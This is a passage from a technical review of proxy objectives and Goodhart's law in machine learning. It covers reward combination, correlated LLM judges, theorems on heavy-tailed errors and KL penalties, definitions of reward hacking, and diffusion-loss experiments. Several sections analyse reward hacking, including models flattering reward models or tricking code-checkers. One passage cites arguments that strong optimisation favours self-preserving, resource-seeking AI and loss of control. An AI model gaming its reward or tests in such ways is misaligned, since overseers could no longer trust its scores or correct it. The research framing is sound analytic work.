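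Moskovitz and colleagues also use constraints as ceilings, to keep training from pushing a reward model's score past the point where it stops being a useful guide. With an inequality constraint, the multiplier can drop to zero at the ceiling, but training on the other criteria may still raise the score. An equality constraint lets the multiplier become negative, which pushes the score back down. Finding the right ceiling requires some access to the true objective, which is a serious limitation when a proxy is used because that access is lacking.

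### A soft "and"

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from probabilities. They count an answer as good on criterion $i$ if people would prefer it to some reference answer. Under the usual model of preferences, the chance of this is $\sigma(r_i-r_i^{\text{ref}})$, where $r_i$ is the answer's reward, $r_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference answer's reward and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the sigmoid function. If the judgements on different criteria are independent for a given answer, the chance that it is good on all of them is the product of these chances. The logarithm of that product is

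$$u=\sum_i\log\sigma\big(r_i-r_i^{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Their example compares a balanced answer with a lopsided one:

| Answer | Chance of being good on the first criterion | Chance on the second | Sum of raw rewards (minus reference) | Chance of being good on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.39 | 0.81 |
| Lopsided | 0.45 | 0.99 | 4.39 | 0.45 |

An answer with a 0.90 chance of beating the reference on each of two criteria has the same total raw reward as one with chances of 0.99 and 0.45, because moving from 0.90 to 0.99 adds as much raw reward as moving from 0.45 to 0.90. Training on the transformed rewards favours the balanced answer by a factor of about 1.8, assuming the standard set-up in which training also penalises the model for drifting from its starting point, here with a penalty weight of 1. The transformation also limits the benefit of improving an answer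 that is already good. Going from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of beating the reference makes an answer about ten times as likely under the raw reward, but only about 1% more likely under the transformed one.

The "and" is soft because the log-sigmoid is nearly a straight line far below the reference value and nearly flat far above it. When an answer scores far below the reference on both criteria, the rule is almost an ordinary sum, so a gain on one offsets an equal loss on the other. The reference values also act as weights, because further gains on a criterion with a low reference soon add almost nothing to the objective.

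Independence is a strong assumption. If an answer has a 50% chance of being helpful and a 50% chance of being safe, its chance of being both may be anything from 0 to 50%. Assuming independence gives 25%, but if raters judge an answer safe only when it is unhelpful, the true figure is 0. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that separate rewards are not enough to determine the joint probability.

### Several measures of the same thing

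When several scores measure one quantity, the developer usually averages them to reduce error. Suppose there are $n$ measures, each equal to the true value plus an error with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ (here $\sigma$ is a standard deviation), and the errors of any two measures have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their sum has $n$ terms of $\sigma^2$ and $n(n-1)$ terms of $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average:

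$$\frac{n\sigma^2+n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2}=\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

With $\sigma=1$, $\rho=0.5$ and $n=5$, the variance is 0.6, compared with 0.2 for independent errors. With 25 measures it falls to 0.52, and it stays above 0.5 however many such measures are added. But adding to the first five a single measure of the same quality, whose error is independent of theirs, reduces the variance to 0.44 when all six are weighted equally.

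Dividing the variance of one measure by the variance of the average gives the number of independent measures that would do equally well, $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, which cannot exceed $1/\rho$. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies this formula to nine language models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%, while a simulation with independent errors predicted about 94% for the majority vote. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct and deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible minority readings.

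*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges with an average error correlation of 0.206 provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. A test that treats their votes as independent understates the variance by a factor of about 2.85, so its margins of error are too narrow by a factor of about 1.7. Differences in model family or prompt style did not explain the shared errors, so varying them does not necessarily make the judges independent.

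The formula also assumes that the errors average out to zero. A judge that adds one point to every answer doesn't change a ranking, but one that fails occasionally can. In *RoPoLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) describe judges that sometimes produce malformed output, which the software records as zero. If four judges give an answer 7 points and the fifth is recorded as zero, the mean is 5.6 but the median is still 7. For scores with several parts, they recommend a version of the median that tolerates bad failures in just under half of the judges. No median can remove a preference for long answers if most of the judges share it.

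### Whether enough criteria capture the task

Huang and colleagues hoped that enough relevant criteria would capture the final task. But the number of criteria is misleading because criteria, like judges, can share the same error. Three versions of word overlap would all give the higher score to the aspirin warning without its "not".

A check on whether the prohibition survives would add new information, but its effect depends on how it is combined with word overlap. On simple word overlap, the dangerous sentence scores 0.67 higher than the correct paraphrase "aspirin is forbidden for this patient". If the check adds $w$ points when the prohibition survives, the paraphrase scores higher overall only when $w > 0.67$. If the check is a constraint instead, it excludes the dangerous sentence whatever its overlap.

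Huang and colleagues make a related objection to repairing likelihood with a *regulariser*, an extra term that rewards or penalises a chosen property. They argue that if likelihood is a poor measure of the task, a trade-off between likelihood and another term is not guaranteed to be more meaningful or easier to minimise. The mixture that is 99% noise shows how such a repair can fail. Log-likelihoods differ so much between models of photographs that a penalty of, say, 100 nats on noise would have little effect on which model scores best.

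A partial criterion can still be useful, even though the objection is correct about guarantees. If every acceptable output has some property, a reliable test for that property rules out a known failure and never rejects a good output. Convolutional discriminators are useful in this way because they can detect blur. The outputs that pass may still be bad, and there are theorems on what strong optimisation does to properties that no criterion covers.

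Such a test also has to be accurate, which is difficult. The simplest check on the leaflet would be to search for the word "not". This would reject the dangerous sentence, but also the correct paraphrase, which uses "forbidden" instead. It would accept "the patient must not forget to take aspirin", which has a word overlap of 75%.

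## Theorems on what strong optimisation does to an imperfect proxy

A check that some bad leaflets can pass does little harm when a hospital is choosing between two drafts. A search through a million drafts is more likely to turn up one that passes for the wrong reasons. Several theorems describe what happens as the search gets harder, and many of them start by writing the proxy as a sum:

$$M = G + \xi.$$

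Here $M$ is an option's proxy score, $G$ is its true value and $\xi$ is the error. An option can be a sentence, a trained model or a way of behaving. Optimising harder means keeping only the options above a higher proxy score.

### Two kinds of error

Suppose first that $G$ and $\xi$ are independent and both standard normal. An option that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2, because the two terms have the same distribution and so contribute equally on average. Only half of any gain in score is therefore a gain in true value, on average, but searching more options always raises the expected true value of the one with the best score. It is about 1.8 for the best of 100 options and about 3.4 for the best of a million.

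Now let half of the options be good, with a true value of 1, and the other half bad, with a true value of −1. The error is at least 1 for every option and exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$. (Its average is not zero, but adding the same constant to every score doesn't change a ranking.)

| Minimum proxy score | Share of options that reach it | Their average true value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 |
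| 2 | 52% | 0.93 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.11% | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.0001% | 0.03 |

Mild selection works very well here, but extreme selection is hardly better than picking at random. The proxy's correlation with true value across all options is 0.76, compared with 0.71 in the normal example, so this proxy looks like the better one before anyone optimises it.

To score above 100, a good option needs an error above 99 and a bad option needs one above 101. An error above 101 is 94% as likely as one above 99, so being good barely raises an option's chance of scoring above 100. If the error were normal with mean zero and the same variance, the odds would be about 40,000 to 1 that an option scoring only 4 was good. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any decaying exponential, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

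As long as the error is independent of the true value, a better option is at least as likely to pass any proxy threshold as a worse one. The options that pass therefore can't be worse on average than the ones the search started with. In the table, the average true value can fall to zero but not below it.

This protection disappears if bad options have heavier-tailed errors than good ones. Suppose the errors of good options exceed $x$ with probability $1/x^4$, and the bad options are unchanged. The average true value is now 0.21 among options scoring above 4, −0.66 among those above 10 and −0.98 among those above 100, although the overall correlation has risen to 0.80.

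### The variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a proxy can fail.

*Regressional* failure happens because selecting for the proxy also selects for its error. It is the only kind of failure in the example with normal distributions, where the true gain is half the apparent gain.

In *extremal* failure, options with extreme proxy scores differ from the ordinary options on which people observed the correlation between proxy and true value. In the heavy-tailed example, the true value largely determines which options score above 2, but the error determines which options score above 100.

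*Causal* failure happens when someone raises a proxy that does not cause the goal. Suppose patients who understand a leaflet are more likely to sign a slip confirming that they have read it. A hospital could find its clearer leaflets by looking for high signing rates, but requiring everyone to sign would raise the rates without improving understanding.

*Adversarial* failure involves another party with its own aims, like the loan applicants in Hennessy and Goodhart's model who alter their data. Such a party deliberately raises the error and tends to do so for options that would otherwise score badly, so the error is no longer independent of the true value.

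The theorems below deal mainly with regressional and extremal failure.

### Tails of independent errors

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out several cases with an independent error.

| True value | Error | What happens as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The average true value reaches a plateau |
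| Normal | Normal | The average true value keeps rising, while its correlation with the proxy among the selected options slowly approaches zero |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | The average true value rises, then falls back to where it started |
| Power law | Power law | If the true value has the heavier tail, the proxy becomes almost perfect among the top options; if the error does, the correlation there becomes negative |

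They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful. The harm can come from errors that follow a power law. If such an error is known to exceed some large $x$, it exceeds $x$ on average by an amount proportional to $x$. A bad option needs a larger error to pass a given threshold on the proxy score, so it also tends to overshoot the threshold by more. The highest scores among the options that pass therefore tend to belong to the worse ones.

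El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule for safe selection: if the proxy's correlation with the goal is $\rho$, keep at least a share $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ of the options. A correlation of 0.99 then allows selecting the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. They derive the rule for small power-law errors and a bounded goal, and it can be far off in other cases. In the example with good and bad options, it would require keeping 87% of them, although keeping 52% gives a much better average.

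*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general result for independent errors. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than above) and the tail of the true value is sufficiently lighter, the average true value returns to its starting level as the threshold rises. The proof divides the possible true values into four ranges. Very low and very high values are too rare to matter. A moderately high value combined with a moderately high error is less likely than a single extreme error. For the remaining, ordinary values, the tail of the error is so flat that the threshold barely changes their relative frequencies.

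They also prove the opposite for errors whose tails are lighter than every exponential curve. In that case, if the true value has no upper limit, its average also grows without limit.

### Errors that depend on the true value

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case in which optimisation does unlimited harm. The proxy's error has mean zero and the same variance at every true value, but its tail is heavier for worse options, and true values have no lower limit. As selection becomes stricter, it picks out worse and worse options, and their average true value falls towards minus infinity.

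With dependence, a light tail is no guarantee of safety either. Kwa and colleagues consider a standard normal true value with a normal error of variance 4 when the true value is between −1 and 1, and no error otherwise. The error is light-tailed and unbiased everywhere. Extreme scores nevertheless come almost entirely from the middle band, so the average true value stays bounded however strict the selection. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It should be 1, because within the band a higher true value still makes it easier to pass.)

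Majka and El-Mhamdi study two dependent cases. In the first, $G$ and $\xi$ are jointly normal with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$. An option that scores $m$ then has an expected true value of

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

The proxy and the goal are positively correlated across all options exactly when $a+c$ is positive. So if the variables are jointly normal, a proxy that starts out positively correlated with the goal never becomes harmful.

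In the second case, options with a low true value tend to have large errors, and the average true value falls towards zero, the lowest value possible. A lighter tail lowers the average further. The average is 1 before selection. When the proxy score has to exceed ten times the smallest possible error, the formula gives an average of about 0.01 for one tail and 0.001 for a lighter one.

A small simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how dependence might arise in practice. A recommender shows content to a user whose stated preferences drift towards what they have already seen, and the proxy underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, the correlation between proxy and goal was 0.8, but the version with the best proxy score had a true score of 986, when the best available was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the example suggestive rather than compelling.

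### KL penalties

When developers train a language model on a reward model, the usual penalty for drifting from the starting point, or base model, is a KL divergence. If $\pi$ is the trained model, $\pi_0$ is the base model and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[M] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The hope is that the reward model is reliable on text like the base model's, so that staying close will prevent serious errors.

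Kwa and colleagues prove that this hope can fail. If the rewards of the base model's outputs are heavy-tailed, then for any target reward and any KL divergence, however small, some model has an average reward above the target while staying within that divergence of the base model. The proof uses a model that produces extremely high rewards slightly more often and is otherwise almost unchanged. For example, if the base model's rewards exceed $x$ with probability $1/x^3$, a model that produces rewards above 10,000 in one output out of a thousand raises the average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats. If rewards were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require at least 112.5 nats. When the true value is light-tailed, the average true value of such models approaches the base model's as the divergence shrinks.

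The theorem covers language models because text grows one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text. It proves that the models it describes exist, but doesn't show that training would produce them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, which could still improve the true value.

They also prove a reassuring result for errors that are light-tailed and independent of the true value. The best model under a KL penalty multiplies the base probability of each output by a number proportional to $e^{M/\beta}$. Since $M = G + \xi$, this factor is the product of $e^{G/\beta}$ and $e^{\xi/\beta}$. Because the error $\xi$ is independent of the true value $G$, the distribution of true values is the same as if training had used $G$ itself. Weakening the penalty then raises the average true value without limit, provided true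 values have no upper bound. The theorem requires tails lighter than exponential, because with an exponential error no best model exists once $\beta$ is small enough.

To find out which theorem applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. The rewards looked roughly normal in most of their samples, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for strings that score unusually well, but using the best one in 1% of outputs would have required 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed. The theorem for independent, light-tailed errors rules out overoptimisation, but experiments with reward models have found it, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent of the true value.

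### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers proxies that omit part of what matters, instead of proxies with random error. In their model, the person the system works for cares about several attributes of the world, all of which draw on limited resources, and the proxy includes only some of them. The paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising any such proxy indefinitely makes overall utility arbitrarily low.

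For example, a translation office might have 10 hours to divide between the accuracy and the clarity of a leaflet. If it spends $a$ hours on accuracy and $b$ on clarity, the leaflet's value is $\ln a + \ln b$, but the proxy counts only $a$.

| Hours on accuracy | Hours on clarity | Unused hours | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 1.39 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | 0 | −4.61 |

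At first the optimiser can raise the proxy by using idle hours, and the leaflet gets better. Once these run out, it can raise the proxy further only by taking time away from making the leaflet clear, and the proxy does not penalise this.

Whether the loss is unlimited depends on the shape of the true value. If it were $\sqrt a + \sqrt b$, the office would rise from 2.83 to 4.24 and then fall to 3.16, still better than the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that utility can be higher if the proxy may refer to the full state of the world, or if the person can update the proxy over time.

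### Proxies that nobody can hack

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *unhackable* if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. They show that this condition is extremely hard to meet when a system may choose its actions at random.

Suppose outcomes A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and proxy rewards of 0, 2 and 3. The proxy ranks all three correctly. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) that produces A half the time and C half the time has an average of 1.5 on both rewards. Switching to B every time raises the proxy reward to 2 but lowers the true reward to 1.

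A policy's expected reward is the sum of each reward multiplied by how often the policy earns it. Each reward function therefore has one direction in which it rises fastest. Unless the proxy and the true reward share this direction, some small change of policy raises one and lowers the other. If the available policies include every small change around some starting point, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the available policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant.

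Useful unhackable proxies do exist when the list of policies is finite. For example, the proxy above is unhackable if the system can only choose "always A", "always B" or "always C". *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version of this existence theorem, which requires that the policies' visit counts (how often they visit each situation and take each action) do not all lie on one line.

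The definition counts any exchange of true reward for proxy reward as a failure, even if the system ends up far better than it began. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead defines hacking as when a policy optimised for a correlated proxy has a lower true reward than a base policy. If the base policy is the even mixture of A and C, the policy with the highest proxy reward always produces C and doubles the true reward, so the proxy is not hackable in this sense. This definition is more useful to a developer deciding whether to train at all. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls it the less strict definition and uses it to prove a guarantee for rewards corrected by feedback.

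### Stopping early

Optimising a proxy can help at first and do harm later, so the natural remedy is to stop in time. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule from the same geometry. The possible visit counts form a solid with flat faces, and training moves through this solid in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. When training reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face. The proxy keeps rising, but moving in the new direction may lower the true reward.

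Suppose the proxy points due east, and the designer knows only that the true reward points within 60° of east. Moving east raises every reward in that range. If training then meets a face that forces it to turn 45° to the north, a true reward pointing 60° south of east would be 105° from the new direction, so continuing would lower it. The rule is to stop whenever the turn plus the uncertainty exceeds 90°.

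The rule prevented overoptimisation in all the experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. In the example, the true reward could equally well point 60° north of east, and continuing would then have been almost ideal. The designer also has to know an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, even though nobody has written the true reward down.

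### How many bits a safe proxy needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy ask how much a proxy would have to contain for an extremely capable system to optimise it safely. They define catastrophe using two cases. In the first, a robot controlled by a random network falls over and does neither good nor harm. In the second, a superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function might rearrange the world into something useless to people. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the values of these two cases. The threshold may be as high as the first value, in which case any performance worse than the random network's is catastrophic.

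True rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The theorem says that to avoid catastrophe, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

$$\frac{1}{p}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big).$$

Here $\mathrm{Bern}(q)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $q$. $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises the best reward function chosen without any information. $p$ is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome it aimed for.

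The KL term measures how hard it is to identify one safe outcome. But that outcome may be impossible in the actual environment, so the proxy must identify a safe alternative for every situation. If each outcome is possible in one in a million environments, the proxy needs about a million alternatives. Since the theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, the bits needed to identify each alternative add up.

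With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2 = 0.01$ and $p$ equal to one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits. Each choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so supplying that many bits would take at least 2.3 million comparisons, which is a lot but not impossible. Marklund and colleagues get much larger numbers by suggesting that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes. But their derivation counts the bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, which depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one in a billion is safe, 30 bits are enough.

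Independence between outcomes is also a strong assumption, because it means that learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about whether another is. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes that share a reward. They argue that the factor $1/p$ stays large if all outcomes in a group are possible in the same environments. If each outcome were instead possible independently of the others in its group, a group of ten million would nearly always contain a possible one, and the factor would shrink from a million to about 1.

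Their second result, which they call Goldilocks' law, concerns agents with limited optimisation pressure. The agent starts from the best uninformed policies, with a KL penalty for moving away from them. If some of these policies are sometimes better than others, then for any number of bits, however small, there is a proxy containing at most that much information and a level of pressure at which the agent does better than it did at the start. Light pressure shifts probability towards policies with a higher proxy reward, which helps whenever proxy and true reward are positively correlated among the starting policies. The theorem does not show how to find the proxy or the right pressure, and the gain may be tiny.

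### The case for a limit on optimisation

Maier and colleagues apply the theorems on tails to practice, where they consider misspecification inevitable. Nobody can measure the tail of the resulting discrepancy, because the goal has no formula. In general-purpose AI, the discrepancy can grow in the many respects that the proxy does not constrain, so its tail is unlikely to be thinner than the goal's. They therefore regard the harmful regime as a plausible default. Since nobody can tell in advance where it begins, they call for a principled limit on optimisation, such as stopping training early or restricting the model's capacity.

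Maier and colleagues add that strong optimisation favours systems that preserve themselves and acquire resources, because doing so helps with almost any objective. Failure could then mean an irreversible loss of control. This argument does not come from the theorems on tails, and they cite critics who dispute it, including Thorstad (2024) and Southan, Ward and Semler (2025).

The theorems on tails do not by themselves support the claim by Maier and colleagues that avoiding the harmful regime requires the error to have a thinner tail than the goal. If the goal is normal with variance 1 and the error is independent and normal with variance 4, the error has the thicker tail, yet an option scoring $m$ has an expected true value of $m/5$. An exponential error with a bounded goal leads to a plateau rather than harm.

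Maier and colleagues also don't discuss dependence between the error and the goal. If the two are independent, selection can lose its earlier gains but can't push the goal below its starting level. The goal can fall below that level only if the error depends on it, and then the thickness of the tail is no longer enough to determine the outcome, as Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case shows. They do acknowledge that the results they cite hold only for specific families of distributions.

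Another difficulty with treating the tail as decisive is that it can depend on how the objective is scaled. Maier and colleagues allow any rescaling of the objective that preserves its order, and their own example for a non-negative loss, $\exp(-\text{loss})$, always lies between 0 and 1. Such a rescaling can change the tail of the discrepancy from heavy to bounded, even though selecting the top 1% picks the same models before and after.

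Even if harm from strong optimisation were the default, we could not tell whether a given limit was low enough without knowing where the harm begins. A limit could still be a sensible precaution against irreversible harm, but that argument requires estimates of how likely the harm is and how much benefit the limit gives up, and the theorems provide neither. Even if nobody can predict the breaking point, people may be able to detect it during training by regularly judging samples of the model's output.

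El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorems do support their weaker conclusion that a correlation between measure and goal is not strong evidence that maximising the measure is safe.

### Which assumptions hold in current training

| Result | Error or proxy | Reward | Available options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict selection gains nothing | Error independent of true value, heavy-tailed | Unbounded | Draws from a fixed distribution |
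| A KL penalty fails to prevent exploits | Any error that makes the reward heavy-tailed | Unbounded | Any change to the base model's probabilities |
| Omitted attributes run out | Some attributes missing | True value can fall without limit | Anything the shared resources allow |
| No useful unhackable proxy | Any proxy with a different ranking | Any | Includes every small change of policy |
| A safe proxy needs many bits | Rewards of different outcomes independent | Between −1 and 1 | Best policy in a known environment |

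The least plausible of these assumptions is that the proxy's error is independent of the true value. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how training pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data. For these outputs, features such as length or an authoritative tone dominate the score. Flattery that raises an answer's score often also makes the answer worse, so the error and the true value are linked.

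Whether the reward is bounded depends on the method. Wang and colleagues describe training on mathematics and code with checkers that return a discrete verdict. A pass-or-fail reward can't have a heavy tail, but it can still be wrong. If a model solves a problem correctly in 10% of attempts and tricks the test in 1%, 91% of the passing attempts are correct. On a harder problem that it solves in only 0.1% of attempts, with the same rate of tricking the test, the share is 9%. Reward models have no built-in limit, but because the number of texts of a given length is finite, their rewards can resemble a heavy-tailed distribution only up to some maximum. A bounded reward would prevent the exploit in Kwa and colleagues' KL theorem, as they point out, but it would not correct a ranking that puts bad answers first.

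Skalse and colleagues' theorem requires that a model be able to make every small change to its policy. No real model can, because there are vastly more possible texts than parameters. The argument still works on a smaller scale. Wherever the proxy and the true reward rise fastest under different changes to the parameters, some small adjustment raises one and lowers the other, though training may not make that adjustment. The assumption that an agent finds the best policy in a known environment is much further from current practice, since training stops early and penalises drift from the starting model.

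Developers also seldom keep the objective fixed. They collect new comparisons, retrain their reward models and repair tests that a model has learned to exploit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results suggest that such updates can help, and Marklund and colleagues propose learning preferences continuously to avoid their bound. Wang and colleagues warn that a model and its evaluator can adapt to each other and end up with the same blind spots. Developers often freeze a model's parameters once it is in use, and the model then no longer explicitly maximises any reward. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such a frozen system is safe.

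## Experiments that change the training loss and keep the model

Theorems about surrogates and strong optimisation give bounds and limits that may be far from how a real network behaves. Researchers measure how much the loss matters in practice by training the same network twice on the same data, changing only the loss, and comparing the two models on a metric closer to the final task.

These experiments often change more than the loss, because a new loss may need a different step size, extra sampling or a second network. The choice of measure also limits what the comparison can show. A translation system trained on BLEU should score higher on BLEU than one trained on likelihood, so a higher score only confirms that the optimisation worked. To find out whether the translations improved, researchers need a measure that neither system was trained on, preferably the judgement of readers.

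### Handwritten eights and digits that sum to 25

Huang and colleagues compared a GAN with a *variational autoencoder* (VAE). A VAE has an encoder, which compresses a picture into a few numbers, and a decoder, which turns them back into a picture. Training maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood. Huang and colleagues made the VAE's decoder nearly identical to the GAN's generator and its encoder similar to the GAN's discriminator, so the main difference was the loss.

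One test used Thin-8, a set of 1,585 handwritten eights at up to 512 by 512 pixels. A GAN and a VAE each had to generate an eight from 16 numbers. The GAN's eights looked sharp at every size. At high resolution the VAE's were blurry, with grey strokes instead of white, and some looked like the average of two different eights.

A typical VAE compares images pixel by pixel with a squared error, which favours grey pixels when the target is uncertain. Suppose that, given the decoder's input, two images of an eight are equally likely to be the target. Each has $n$ white pixels (value 1) on a black background (value 0), and their thin strokes don't overlap.

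| Picture the decoder draws | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| One of the two eights | $n$ |
| Nothing | $n$ |
| Both eights in half-bright grey | $n/2$ |

A perfect eight in the wrong place is no better than a blank picture, and a grey blend of both halves the error.

Huang and colleagues judged the eights by eye. For a quantitative test, they listed all 5,631 ordered sequences of five digits that sum to 25 and used 80% of them for training. Each training picture showed one sequence in a row, made from real handwritten digits. After training, they used a digit classifier to identify the digits in the generated rows. The GAN's sums clustered around 25, though many rows had a different sum. The VAE's sums were more spread out and not centred on 25.

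They also counted how many of the valid combinations each model produced in a fixed number of samples. The GAN produced the most, both among the training combinations and among the 20% left out of training. The VAE produced fewer than a baseline that picked each of the five digits independently, according to how often it occurred. This is a poor result, because only about 6% of the baseline's rows should sum to 25. Huang and colleagues don't explain why the VAE did worse.

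The baseline was itself fitted by maximum likelihood, so likelihood alone can't be the cause. But the baseline only had to output digits, while the VAE had to generate images of them that were legible enough for a classifier. If the classifier tended to read blurred digits as the same few numbers, the VAE would seem to cover less than it did. This is a guess, but asking people to read the rows could test it.

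A stricter comparison uses exactly the same generator for both objectives and no encoder. Huang and colleagues cite a 2017 comparison of this kind, in which Danihelka and colleagues trained a generator with a computable likelihood separately on a likelihood objective and an adversarial one. The adversarial objective gave better-looking pictures. These results predate modern diffusion models.

### Reweighting the diffusion loss

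Diffusion models provided a cleaner experiment, because only the weights in the loss changed. The loss is a weighted sum, over many noise levels, of a network's squared errors in predicting the noise in a picture. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with each of two sets of weights. One set makes the sum a bound on the log-likelihood, and in their set-up it gives the second-lowest of 1,000 noise levels about 27 times the weight of the hundredth-lowest. The other set weights all levels equally.

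| Weights | FID (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) | Bits per colour value (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood bound | 13.51 | 7.67 | 3.70 |
| Equal | 3.17 | 9.46 | 3.75 |

FID measures how much generated pictures differ from real ones in the features that an image classifier computes. The Inception score is higher when a classifier recognises clear objects of many kinds. Equal weights improved both scores a lot but made the likelihood slightly worse, by 0.05 bits per value, or about 154 bits for a whole picture.

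Ho and colleagues found that the likelihood depends mostly on details too small to see. In their best model, more than half of the bits needed to store a picture describe differences of about one brightness step on a scale from 0 to 255. The network learns these details at the lowest noise levels. Giving those levels less weight in the loss can focus training on removing heavier noise, the stage that determines the larger shapes.

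Whether equal weights helped depended on what the network had to output. Ho and colleagues also trained a network to predict the average of the slightly less noisy picture instead of the noise. It reached an FID of 13.22 with the likelihood weights, but its training was unstable with an unweighted squared error.

Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, worked out how the reweighted losses relate to likelihood. They write the common diffusion losses in one form,

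$$\mathcal{L}_w = \tfrac12\int w(\lambda)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\|\hat\epsilon-\epsilon\|^2\big]\,d\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the logarithm of the ratio of signal to noise, $\epsilon$ is the true noise, $\hat\epsilon$ is the network's prediction and $w$ is the weight. With $w = 1$ everywhere, this is the likelihood bound, apart from a constant.

Their main theorem is easiest to see with only three noise levels. Let $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ be the errors from the least to the most noise. Then $e_1+e_2+e_3$ is the likelihood bound for clean pictures, $e_2+e_3$ is the bound for pictures that already contain a little noise, and $e_3$ is the bound for very noisy ones. With weights of 1, 2 and 3,

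$$e_1+2e_2+3e_3=(e_1+e_2+e_3)+(e_2+e_3)+e_3.$$

Training with these weights therefore still maximises a likelihood bound, but on a mixture of clean and noisy pictures. The same is true whenever the weights never fall as the noise increases. With weights of 1, 3 and 2, which fall at the end, the sum becomes $(e_1+e_2+e_3)+2(e_2+e_3)-e_3$. The last bound is subtracted, so the loss is no longer an average of likelihood bounds.

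Flow matching satisfies the condition. Its weight is $e^{-\lambda/2}$, so a level with 100 times as much noise as signal gets ten times the weight of a level with equal amounts. But the most popular diffusion loss when Kingma and Gao wrote gave the highest weight to the middle levels, so the theorem doesn't cover it. (*Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) discusses an extension to such weights.)

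Kingma and Gao then tried weights that satisfy the condition. On ImageNet pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, the best version lowered the FID from 1.85 to 1.68. Three of the other four versions also improved it, and one made it worse. In a different set-up, weights that break the condition gave an FID of 1.43, while the best version from the first set-up gave 1.55. The theorem explains what the reweighted losses have in common with likelihood, but these results give little reason to think that satisfying its condition produces better pictures.

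Likelihood and picture quality also conflict less than the 2020 experiment suggested. *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) reduced the bits per value from 3.99 to 3.77 on small ImageNet pictures by using 4,000 noise levels instead of 1,000. According to *Optimizing Few-Step Sampler for Diffusion Probabilistic Model* (2024), a weighted sum of the equal-weight loss and the likelihood bound later improved both FID and likelihood.

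### Training on whole sentences

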